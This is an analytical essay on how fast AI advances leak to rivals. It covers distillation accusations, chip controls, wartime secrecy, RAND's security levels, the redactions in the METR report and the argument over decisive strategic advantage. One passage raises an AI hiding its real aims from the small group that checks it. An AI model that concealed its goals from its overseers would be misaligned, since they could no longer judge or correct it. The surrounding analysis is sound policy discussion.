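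Thieves may take methods or the models themselves. The lawsuits over departing staff concern methods and other internal files, while the research organisation RAND has catalogued the ways an attacker might steal a model's weights. A company with stolen weights could match the leader within days, so lags of several months suggest that the makers of open-weight models are not simply releasing stolen ones. The lags are weaker evidence about intelligence services, which would have good reason to keep a stolen model secret.

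### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers, which doesn't require breaking into the developer's systems. The new model learns from worked examples instead of finding good answers by trial and error. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes the method as widely used and legitimate, for instance when a company makes a cheaper version of its own model. Anthropic objects to competitors using false accounts to distill its models.

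In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In June Anthropic told American senators that the Chinese technology company Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*).

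By September, Anthropic had accused seven China-based laboratories of distilling Claude. According to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), one Alibaba campaign involved 151 million exchanges. Some laboratories had allegedly bought transcripts from resellers or quietly passed their own customers' requests to Claude. The same month, American government agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting abilities from American models.

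Even if every accusation is true, these numbers don't show how much time distillation saved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures do not measure distillation's role in China's AI industry. The number of exchanges is a poor substitute, because a few well-chosen questions may be worth more than millions of routine ones. *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* attributes more than 13 million of the exchanges alleged in February to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. That is roughly 1% as many, but it doesn't mean DeepSeek benefited only 1% as much.

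In August 2026, eight researchers reported that outsiders could recover the hidden reasoning of leading American models. One of them, Joachim Schaeffer, told the technology news site The Stack that some Chinese models behaved as if they had learned from such reasoning, but stressed that "there's no proof".

Chinese critics question Anthropic's motives. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of research at the industry institute of SenseTime, a Chinese AI company. Tian called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and noted that distillation is common across the industry. The article appeared in Global Times, a state-run newspaper, and Tian has ties to the accused industry. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, but neither side's interest shows whether its account is accurate.

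GLM-5.3 came close to matching Mythos Preview, which Z.ai could not simply sign up to use. This suggests that a follower can match a leading model without distilling that model. But GPT-5.5, which scored slightly higher than GLM-5.3 on Epoch's cyber index, had been on public sale since April. Z.ai might have learned from other Claude models or from GPT-5.5, or reached this level through its own work.

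The law is unsettled. Anthropic said the companies it accused in February had broken its terms of service and its ban on users in certain regions. Fortune (2026) describes how hard it is to distinguish theft from standard industry practice. American trade secret law forbids obtaining secrets by misrepresentation, which might cover opening accounts under false names. But it allows reverse engineering, and an answer that a company sells to any paying customer is hard to call a secret. A court might therefore find that a competitor broke its contract without finding that it stole anything.

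### Chips as an advantage that cannot leak

A company's supply of chips gives it an advantage even if its rivals know exactly how many it has. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

Europe has even less compute than China and is further behind. Negele, Juijn and colleagues estimated in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (2025) that European AI companies were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier and that Europe hosted 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. This fits the view that compute determines who leads, but Europe also had less investment and fewer top researchers. Amazon, one of the world's largest owners of data centres, does not fit this view, since its best open-weight model was about twice as far behind as Moonshot's.

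Chinese companies have partly made up for their chip shortage by renting Nvidia chips in data centres in other countries, which American export controls did not prevent. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. It requires a licence for advanced chips intended for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

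Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). If it now releases a major model every six months, each two months behind the leader at launch, its latest model is eight months behind just before the next release. With a year between releases, that would rise to 14 months, and the average lag would rise from five months to eight, even if secrets were no better protected. This assumes that each new model is still only two months behind at launch, which may be too hopeful for a company with fewer chips.

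Nathan Lambert suggests in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that closed developers could also pull ahead by training models directly on feedback from their users. A rival that knew how to do this could still lack the users. The maker of a model that people download and run on their own computers sees little of how they use it.

### How to tell leaks from independent discovery

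Dated research records would be the best evidence of whether a company discovered a technique itself or learned it from elsewhere. A company that discovers a technique itself usually has a record of failed attempts, while one that has learned the answer can go almost straight to it, as Kurchatov did when he told his colleagues which lines of research looked promising. An investigator who could compare two companies' experiments could often tell which had happened. A court might obtain such records in a lawsuit between American companies, but would have little chance of getting them from a laboratory in China.

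Developers could also mark their models' answers. Mapmakers used to add fake streets so they could recognise copies of their maps. An AI company could train harmless oddities into a model and look for them in its competitors' models. Finding them would be good evidence of distillation, but a competitor's model could also have picked them up from AI-written text that people posted online. The oddities also wouldn't show how much the competitor had gained.

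An experiment could measure how much a model gains from training on a stronger model's answers, without any help from the accused companies. Researchers would take two copies of the same partly trained model and, using equal compute, train one on those answers, with permission, and the other on the best data available without them. If the first copy scored higher, they could work out how many months of ordinary progress the difference represented. They would need to repeat the experiment with different amounts of data, since the gain from 150,000 answers may be very different from the gain from 150 million.

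Another approach is to compare how quickly rivals match models that anyone can use and models limited to selected partners. If distillation is the main reason rivals catch up quickly, they should take noticeably longer to match the restricted models. There are too few restricted models to settle this yet, and developers tend to restrict their most capable ones, which would be harder to match anyway.

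Sudden interruptions are useful too, as they were in the study of East German spying. When Anthropic closes a group of fraudulent accounts, the companies using them should fall behind similar companies that lost none, if the accounts mattered and can't be quickly replaced. The November chip rule is a different kind of interruption, which reduces Chinese developers' compute without changing what they know. If Moonshot's lag soon grows, compute was probably a large part of how it kept up. But American companies are cracking down on distillation at the same time, so it may be hard to tell which change slowed Moonshot down.

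## Whether stricter secrecy slows leaks and what it costs

American AI companies are trying to make their models harder to copy, which is worthwhile only if such efforts can slow leaks. The industrial surveys can't show whether they do, because their averages combine careful firms with careless ones. Better evidence comes from the Second World War, when the American government limited what scientists could tell one another and stopped thousands of inventors from publishing.

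### Compartments in the Manhattan Project

General Groves wanted people on the Manhattan Project to know only what their own work required. According to the Nuclear Museum, workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, and nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission. At Los Alamos, a nine-and-a-half-foot fence surrounded the technical area. The library kept a list of people with access to secret documents, according to a history from OSTI, the Energy Department's technical information office.

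Some scientists thought the rules would cripple the work. The physicist Edward Condon, who was to stand in for Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, resigned in April 1943. *Here's your damned organization chart*, an account of how the laboratory was organised, quotes his complaint that the policy left Oppenheimer working with "three hands tied behind" his back. Condon worried most that Los Alamos would lose touch with the other parts of the project it depended on.

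Oppenheimer insisted on a weekly colloquium at Los Alamos where scientists could discuss their problems. Groves complained that the talks covered too much of the overall project, and they compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians. Groves still banned discussion of production schedules, and of engineering details at the project's reactor laboratory in Chicago and its uranium plants at Oak Ridge, even though the scientists at Los Alamos needed this information.

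No one can say how much the secrecy rules delayed the American bomb project, because there was no second project with looser rules to compare it with. One delay in the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme can be dated. Officials held stolen fusion data for more than a year before passing it to the physicists who needed it.

Secrecy rules on the atomic bomb project did not stop people from talking. *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (Aftergood, 2014) reports that security officers opened more than 1,500 investigations into unauthorised disclosures. That figure partly reflects how hard the officers looked, and it doesn't show how many secrets reached another country.

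Groves's secrecy rules did not stop the Manhattan Project's most important secret from leaking. Fuchs described the plutonium bomb to Moscow within months of the Americans settling its main features, faster than the year or so reported by the manufacturers Mansfield surveyed. The rules may still have helped, because the speed of a leak also depends on how hard rivals try to get the secret, and ordinary manufacturers did not have Soviet intelligence working against them.

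The rules may also have limited what each spy could supply. Greenglass, a technician, provided only rough sketches of parts, while Fuchs and Hall were allowed to attend the colloquium. Greenglass also had less training, so the rules don't fully explain the difference. Compartments can't keep a secret from people who need it for their work, as Fuchs did.

### What wartime secrecy orders cost inventors

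Patent records give a better measure of the drawbacks of secrecy. Between 1940 and 1945, the US Patent and Trademark Office issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications that it considered important to the war. Each order withheld the US patent. It also barred the inventor from disclosing the invention or applying for a patent abroad, according to ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019).

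The economist Daniel Gross used these orders as a historical experiment in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2022). The patent office cancelled them all at once at the end of the war, so how long an invention stayed secret depended largely on when its inventor had applied. An application from 1940 could stay secret for five years, and one from 1945 for only a few months. Firms also differed in how many of their applications received orders.

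Firms that received many secrecy orders moved their patenting away from the affected technologies, and some stopped patenting for a time. The effect was strongest among firms that took no part in wartime research, perhaps because they had no government contracts to make up for the lost sales. No order lasted much more than five years, but firms were still avoiding the affected technologies in 1960.

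Later inventors also lost out. Gross found that patents from firms whose inventions stayed secret for long periods were less likely to be cited by future patents. In an earlier version of the study, cited by ITIF, secret patents filed in 1945 received 15% more citations than those filed in 1940. This comparison is weak evidence on its own, because the inventions of 1945 may have been more useful after the war. The firms' behaviour is stronger evidence, though some may have kept inventing in the same areas without applying for patents.

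Gross concludes that the orders appear to have kept the technology out of public view. *WWII Policy Kept Patents Secret, Slowed Innovation* (2019), NBER's summary of the study, says that they kept inventions out of enemy hands. Gross's narrower claim is safer, because the orders restricted what inventors could publish but did not protect against spies in their factories.

### Why methods are harder to guard than models

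RAND has published the most detailed account of what stricter secrecy would involve for AI. In July 2026, it extended its earlier plan for protecting model weights to cover algorithmic insights. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) explain that a developer can keep weights on a few central servers and ban them from laptops, but can't do this with a training method, which exists in code, documents, chat messages and the memories of everyone who worked on it.

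How hard an insight is to protect depends on how complicated it is, how many employees need it, where it is stored and whether outsiders can detect it from the finished product. For example, a trick that takes two sentences to explain is much easier to leak than a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code.

Some of the most valuable insights are simple. The *transformer*, the design behind modern language models, is simple enough that someone could have leaked it in a phone call if its inventors hadn't published it. A developer therefore can't protect its secrets just by securing a few large files.

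Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 routes by which an attacker could obtain an insight:

| Category of attack | Number of routes |
|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 3 |
| Misusing existing passwords and other credentials | 3 |
| Undermining the access control system | 2 |
| Bypassing the access control system | 2 |
| Attacks specific to AI systems | 5 |
| Human intelligence, meaning the use of people as sources | 7 |
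| Gaining access to data or networks, including by surveillance | 9 |
| Gaining physical access to devices or buildings | 9 |
| Attacks through suppliers | 4 |

Most of the routes also apply to weights. The six new ones exist mainly because people can tell each other an insight but not billions of numbers. The experts RAND consulted worried most about human intelligence. They also thought even amateurs could use several of the routes, including exposed passwords and former employees.

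A developer's own AI can also leak secrets. A coding assistant that can read all of a company's code might reveal one team's secret to an employee on another. Replacing researchers with AI systems therefore wouldn't automatically make a secret safer.

A secret can leak through any one of several routes, so closing one has limited value. Suppose that a secret is equally likely to leak in any month and lasts 12 months on average, and that departing staff account for half of the risk. Even if the developer could stop every departure, the secret would last only 24 months on average.

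### Five levels of protection

RAND's five security levels match five kinds of attacker. Each level includes the measures below it, along with the corresponding protections for weights.

| Level | Attack it should stop | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited skills, several days and up to $1,000 | Ordinary good practice, such as two-step login, encrypted disks and monitoring of important computers |
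| 2 | One capable professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; security training; exit procedures for departing staff |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or a disloyal employee | Formal compartments with lists of authorised people; no personal devices for AI research; monitoring of staff behaviour |
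| 4 | A state operation with 100 people, a year and up to $10 million | Computers cut off from outside networks; shielded rooms; two people present for access to the most sensitive insights; limits on travel and remote work |
| 5 | A top-priority state operation with 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion | Isolated facilities; government-style vetting; no remote work; separate suppliers for each compartment; possibly living quarters on site |

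Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say the first four levels would "likely" stop all or most of the attacks they are designed for. For level 5, they say only that someone "could plausibly" claim this. They estimate that the most capable states can each mount more than 100 operations a year of the kind level 4 should stop, so a company at level 3 is exposed to routine espionage as well as rare all-out efforts.

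Compartmentalisation is the central measure from level 2 upwards, and job-change rates in the computer industry suggest that it could greatly slow leaks through staff who change employers. At those rates, a group of 50 people who share a secret will lose its first member to another employer in the industry after less than three months on average, compared with almost two years for a group of five. These figures don't cover leaks through hacking or bribery.

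Level 5 would also hinder research a great deal. No one could belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, although AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. Oppenheimer and Groves had the same argument over the Los Alamos colloquium. Los Alamos had many other features of level 5, including a guarded site where the staff lived, but it made an exception so that scientists could talk to each other about their work.

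Levels 1 and 2 are cheap, and many leading developers may already meet them. Level 3 is roughly what security-conscious defence contractors do. The upper levels could take years to reach, because developers would need special buildings, vetted staff and probably government help. A developer that is only months ahead can't wait until someone threatens its lead before building a level 5 facility.

### How RAND consulted its experts

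RAND held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, to which ten experts contributed in person and ten remotely. The researchers also interviewed eight experts individually. Most participants came from various kinds of security work. Only one was an expert in AI research and one in AI safety, so the study included few of the people best placed to judge how much the rules would slow research.

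The experts answered yes or no to whether each kind of attacker could use each route and whether the proposed defences would work, and the researchers combined their answers into scores from 1 to 5. RAND then strengthened or relaxed the levels where the attackers' abilities and the defences did not match. A high score means that most of the experts thought an attack was possible, but the scores don't measure how common the attack is.

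The cybersecurity and intelligence specialists agreed on the basic measures, the need to compartmentalize information and the danger from insiders, but they disagreed about physical security. Some of the cybersecurity specialists doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most of the intelligence specialists thought them essential for defending against a state. Each group may have been judging by the attacks it knew best.

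The experts disagreed most sharply about productivity. Most on both sides accepted that strict security would reduce it and that the threat was real, but they differed over whether the benefit justified the loss. No workshop could settle that without knowing how long the measures would delay rivals, which RAND did not try to estimate. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues assess which attacks are feasible, but they don't measure how often insights leak, how much sooner insights leak at level 2 than at level 4, or how much a rival gains from a theft.

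### The case against building AGI in secret

Secrecy also harms people outside the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster who asked whether leaks would speed up along with progress, argued in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, April 2025) that developers should not build AGI in secret even if they could.

Kokotajlo guessed that leading AI developers typically announced a new ability three to nine months after achieving it. He expected the delay to grow because executives would fear competitors, public anger and government intervention. A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the most powerful AI in the world had the goals and limits its makers intended. The company's leaders and a few government officials would decide which warnings to take seriously, and would hesitate to consult outside experts because each one might leak information.

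This worries him for two reasons. A small, hurried group could easily fail to notice that an AI was hiding its real aims. And if the AI did obey its makers, those few people would have enormous power over everyone else, and nobody outside the group could see how they used it.

Kokotajlo proposes that developers report what their best internal systems can do, explain publicly why they believe the systems are safe, and let at least ten thousand outside researchers test them under monitoring. Developers would still keep the weights secret. He thinks this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the systems.

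The main objection to openness is that a reckless rival could use the methods a careful developer reveals, spend nothing on safety, and finish first. Kokotajlo held much the same view until he came to think that rivals would race as hard as they could regardless, and that the Chinese government would find out what was happening anyway. He points out that the Manhattan Project hid its work from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

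So Kokotajlo's argument depends partly on how well secrets can be kept. If strict security could hide a breakthrough from China for two years, as Aschenbrenner hoped, openness would do more harm than Kokotajlo thinks. His answer also works better for governments than for companies. A small competitor has no spy service, so it could learn from published test results which abilities are within reach, and use those results to raise money. Even Stalin, who had excellent spies, gave the bomb top priority only after Hiroshima.

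But most of what Kokotajlo wants to publish is about what AI systems can do and whether they are safe. A developer could reveal a lot about both and still keep its training methods secret. This is harder when the best evidence about safety would also help a competitor.

### Anthropic's redactions

In autumn 2026, Anthropic let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR saw internal test scores, figures on how Anthropic divided its computing power, and forecasts for a future model. It also interviewed staff.

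Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) before publication. According to the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, including its estimate that progress had roughly doubled in speed, and say where those conclusions depended on missing evidence.

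Anthropic's reason is plausible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.) Knowing what is holding AI back would be useful both to anyone trying to judge how fast it might improve and to a competitor deciding where to spend its money.

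The redactions matter more because the evidence was ambiguous. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. More readers might have helped to interpret it. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of doing the study, and suggested that Congress demand the full version.

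Some of what Anthropic has withheld does not look like a trade secret. In August it published a risk report and gave METR a fuller, private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in the public version that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research, but wrote in the private one that a greater speed-up was plausible. Admitting this doubt publicly would probably not have helped a competitor much. After reading the private version, METR judged in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. It also thought that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

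The dispute has since reached the British Parliament. On 4 December a House of Commons committee published Anthropic's refusal to give it the full METR report. White (2026), the head of Anthropic's British office, accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and called this "a trade-off". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial secrecy was a reason to keep the material from the public, but not from a committee that would read it in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

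Byrne's proposal resembles Anthropic's existing arrangement with METR, in which a few trusted outsiders see the evidence and everyone else sees their conclusions. This provides some scrutiny at a small risk of leaks, but the public still has to trust those outsiders. The company also decides what counts as sensitive, and nobody outside it can check whether the redactions protect its lead or only its reputation.

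### Testing whether security buys time

Besides making up for the research it slows, stricter security has to keep a method from rivals who might soon discover it themselves. Suppose that a method would leak after six months under ordinary security and after 18 months under stricter security, but that a rival would discover it independently after eight. The rival then gets the method after six months or after eight, so the extra year of secrecy delays it by only two months. If the stricter rules slow the leader's research by 10% during those eight months, the net gain is:

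8 − 6 − (10% × 8) = 1.2 months

A large developer could measure the effects of level 3 by introducing it gradually. It would choose at random which research projects adopted the rules first, then compare how quickly the two groups worked and how soon their methods turned up at competitors. Without random choice, strict security could appear to cause leaks, because companies give the most protection to their most valuable secrets, which rivals also try hardest to steal.

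It is difficult to find out when a competitor has started using a method. The *canary trap*, one of RAND's level 4 measures, could help. An organisation gives each group a slightly different false detail and waits to see which one appears outside. This reveals which group the secret came from, though a thief who checked the details first might not repeat them.

Developers could also test their security by hiring people to try to steal their methods. Ten professionals with a budget of $1 million, which is how RAND describes a level 3 threat, would try to obtain a chosen method from projects secured at level 2 and at level 3. If they succeeded in three weeks at level 2 but had still failed after six months at level 3, the developer would have good evidence that the stricter rules slow this kind of attacker. The test would understate the danger from states and criminals, because hired testers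 can't blackmail anyone or spend years placing an agent on the staff.

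## Whether faster AI progress makes a short lead worth more

Stricter security might add a few months to an AI developer's lead. Those months are worth more when AI is improving faster, because a three-month delay then leaves a rival further behind. Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a lead of months could come to matter as much as a lead of decades once did, but he later found a serious mistake in the argument.

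### Kokotajlo's argument

The argument starts from military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and newer ships outclassed those steamships about a decade later. Kokotajlo thought that at several points in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. Germany in 1939, for example, could probably have beaten the world of 1910. But no country ever got 30 years ahead of all its rivals.

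He then took up Christiano's forecast that AI would change the world as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times as fast. At that speed, 30 years' worth of progress would take between about four months and three years. A project with a lead of that length would have a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning it could take over the world if it chose to.

The leader also has to keep its lead, which depends on how much leaks. Kokotajlo expected leaks and successful spying to become only a little more common, because people would still work in the same kinds of companies and governments and use much the same internet. He also expected investors to support a company for years while it kept its discoveries to itself. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology from going abroad, but he thought a whole economy leaks far more than a single AI project.

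In his scenario, the leading AI companies stop sharing their discoveries and the leader is a year ahead. Leaks, spying and sales then cut its lead to six months. He compared this to 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution, but that would require progress to be 30 to 300 times as fast. At 10 to 100 times the speed, six months is equivalent to only 5 to 50 years. At the slow end of Christiano's range, the leader would therefore have the equivalent of a five-year lead, far short of the 30 years that the historical argument calls for.

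The historical examples are also open to doubt. German tanks sent back to 1910 would soon have needed more fuel and steel than the industry of the time could supply. Kokotajlo's examples are also countries, while a company starts with a tiny share of the world's resources. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, his later reassessment, quotes Christiano as agreeing that a major power could pull ahead this way, but Christiano did not think a company could.

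### How the lead changes if leaks speed up

Suppose progress becomes *s* times as fast and the lag between leader and follower becomes *k* times as short. Measured in progress at the old speed, the lead becomes:

new lead = old lead × s ÷ k

For a six-month lead when progress becomes ten times as fast:

- If the lag stays the same (k = 1), the follower is still six months behind, which is worth five years of progress at the old speed.
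- If the lag also becomes ten times as short (k = 10), the follower is 18 days behind, which is worth six months of progress at the old speed, exactly as before.

Kokotajlo's original argument holds only if *k* stays close to 1, but some parts of a lag may shrink much more than others. Suppose a secret takes three months to reach a rival, who then needs three months to use it. If AI makes only the second part ten times as fast, the lag falls to 3.3 months and the lead is worth 33 months of progress at the old pace. Even if the rival could use the secret instantly, the lead would be worth 30 months, because the secret would take three months to arrive.

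### Why leads can shrink without any leaks

A lead can be measured by how many more ideas the leader has than the follower, or by how long the follower will take to have as many ideas as the leader has now. Kokotajlo confused the two. If everyone finds ideas faster, the follower needs less time to make up the same gap in ideas, even if nobody leaks anything.

The *Review* compares the developers to two identical cars speeding up on a highway ramp. If one enters three seconds before the other, the distance between them grows, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first. The same happens when all developers hoard their ideas and each gets faster only through its own discoveries. Public discoveries are like a strong wind that pushes both cars at once. The distance between them may still grow a little, but the gap in seconds shrinks.

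Kokotajlo considers a leader that finds 10% of its new ideas itself and gets 90% from public sources. Some invented numbers show what this does. The leader starts 36 ideas ahead, and the follower gains one idea a month, so the lead is three years. Progress then rises to ten ideas a month, of which nine are public and the leader finds and keeps one. A year later:

leader's advantage = 36 + (12 × 1) = 48 ideas
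time for the follower to gain 48 ideas = 48 ÷ 9 ≈ 5.3 months

The leader has kept all its secrets and is further ahead in ideas, but its lead in time has fallen from three years to just over five months. That lead drops to four months (36 ÷ 9) on the first day of faster progress, then grows by about three days a month.

The result depends heavily on how many of the new ideas are public:

| Public share of new ideas | Leader's advantage after a year | Follower's lag |
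|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36 ideas | 3.6 months |
| 90% | 48 ideas | 5.3 months |
| 70% | 72 ideas | 10.3 months |
| 50% | 96 ideas | 19.2 months |
| 30% | 120 ideas | 40 months |

After a year, the leader is more than three years ahead only if less than about a third of new ideas are public.

These figures are for a follower that finds nothing itself, picks up every public idea immediately and never learns any of the leader's secrets. If it also found one idea a month, the leader would stay 36 ideas ahead and the lag would be 3.6 months. In the example, all ideas are equally valuable and progress speeds up only once. A leader whose private ideas helped it find more would do better than the table suggests.

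A war probably depends more on how much better one side's technology is than on how soon the other side could match it, so the lag in time may not be what matters. When a reader raised this, Kokotajlo replied that it might be right and that his model was "a bit janky".

The original argument still fails when the lead is counted in ideas. Thirty years of progress at the old speed is 360 ideas. A leader that starts 36 ideas ahead and adds one a month to its lead would need 27 years to get 360 ahead. Kokotajlo still thinks a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of such a period could probably gain a decisive advantage. In the example, that company would need nine years if progress ran at ten ideas a month, but about 11 months at a hundred a month. His revised view is therefore much more plausible at the fast end of Christiano's range than at the slow end.

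### Which leaks would speed up

Kokotajlo still expects leaks to speed up less than technology does, but is unsure whether this is enough to offset the effect of public progress. The answer probably depends on the kind of leak.

Copying files is already fast, but AI could help with the slower steps of getting into the network and working out which files matter. No team of analysts could read 50 terabytes of stolen aircraft data closely, but an AI system might find the important parts in days. The data's owner can also use AI to watch its networks and fix weaknesses before anyone exploits them. Kokotajlo thought new technology could make spying either easier or harder.

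Distillation could also become faster, since AI can write the questions and sort the answers. But if the leader uses its best model only for its own research, a rival can't start distilling it until the leader releases it.

AI should speed up independent discovery more than any other route, because a rival's AI systems can search through possible methods much as the leader's did. But the rival's systems would be less capable, and testing each idea still takes compute. Independent discovery is a reason to expect *k* to rise with *s*, after a delay.

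Job changes and traditional spying would probably not speed up along with AI progress. If five people share a secret, it takes almost two years on average for the first of them to leave. With progress ten times as fast, the field would advance in that time as much as it now does in almost 20 years, so part of what that person knew might no longer be useful. Rival manufacturers took about a year to learn the details of an innovation, and that delay also depended mostly on people.

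*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) cites estimates that a chip factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build and a data centre takes 1.25 to 5.5 years. A rival that needs new buildings to use what it has learned will not catch up in weeks. But the leader may need new buildings too, and then its progress can't speed up tenfold either.

Faster progress also makes stolen knowledge go out of date sooner. Even at the pace of the 1940s, the Soviet copy of the B-29 was becoming obsolete by the time it entered service. A rival that needs three months to understand a stolen training system gains less if the leader replaces that system every two months.

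### How much AI has sped up AI research so far

So far, the speed-up in AI progress is closer to 2 times than 10 times. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's general index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

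The estimate depends on the method. Other ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' are.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examines a different change, the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. These models have improved two to three times as fast as other models on three of the study's four measures, while the fourth showed no acceleration. Together, the two studies make some speed-up likely but leave its size uncertain.

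The source of the speed-up matters as much as its size for Kokotajlo's corrected argument. METR tentatively guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic. Lorica (2026) writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, but METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

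Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI must be helping researchers by far more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence. The reasoning goes like this:

1. A model's ability depends on both training compute and the efficiency of the methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
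2. Better methods need both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times.
3. Researchers find the easiest improvements first, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more work. This brings the figure to perhaps ten.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their speed-up from AI at about 12 times, close to Cotra's estimate, although people often misjudge their own productivity. If Cotra is right, a rival that stole Anthropic's methods but had weaker AI assistants would still fall behind, because it could not find the next improvements as quickly.

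This would make Anthropic's speed-up more of a private advantage than one it shares with rivals, at least while the models responsible for it stay inside the company. Once Anthropic sells a model, any customer can use it for AI research, as far as the contract allows. Other developers also have strong models of their own. The longer a developer uses its best models privately before releasing them, the better its chance of keeping its lead, measured in months.

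Open-weight models trail the leaders by about three months. If progress were twice as fast, a lag that stayed the same would equal six months of progress at the earlier pace, and a lag that halved would equal three. That difference is modest compared with Kokotajlo's decades, but it could become much larger. Cotra expects faster progress to produce better AI researchers, which would speed up progress further, and METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop this over the next year.

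### RAND's model of a lead that grows

A lead can also last because it helps itself grow. In a February 2026 RAND report, Sytsma models this for two competing blocs of countries. The leader starts with an advantage that lasts 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fades. After that, the gaps between the blocs in AI quality, AI use and computing hardware affect one another. Better AI leads to wider use, wider use provides experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware.

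In the simplest case, where hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly, two equations decide whether the lead lasts:

yearly change in technology gap = a × technology gap + b × use gap
yearly change in use gap = c × technology gap + d × use gap

The number *a* is where leaks come in. It is negative if knowledge spreads to the follower faster than the leader's technology feeds its own improvement. For example, with *a* at −0.14 and no other effects, the technology gap would halve in about five years. The number *d* does the same for the use of AI, while *b* and *c* measure how strongly each gap widens the other. The lead fades only if:

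a + d < 0 and a × d > b × c

If *d* is −0.2 and *b* and *c* are both 0.3, the lead fades only when *a* is below −0.45, which means knowledge spreads fast enough to halve the technology gap about every 18 months. If it spreads more slowly, even a small lead grows. The length of the head start affects how large the gap eventually becomes, but not whether it grows.

Scarce hardware limits how widely the leader can use its AI, which slows the growth of its lead. But the leader can still pull away if it turns its extra income into new data centres quickly enough, even if the technology itself spreads fairly freely.

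Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different numbers. In about half the runs, the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years:

| Head start | Runs with a 100-fold gap, fast investment | Runs with a 100-fold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

The lead faded in about a fifth of the runs, whatever the head start. In the rest, the gap grew but stayed small, and the leader was on average about 30% richer after 20 years. According to a blog summary with the same title, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the 100-fold gap typically took about 10 years to appear when AI was speeding up its own improvement and 14.5 years when it was not.

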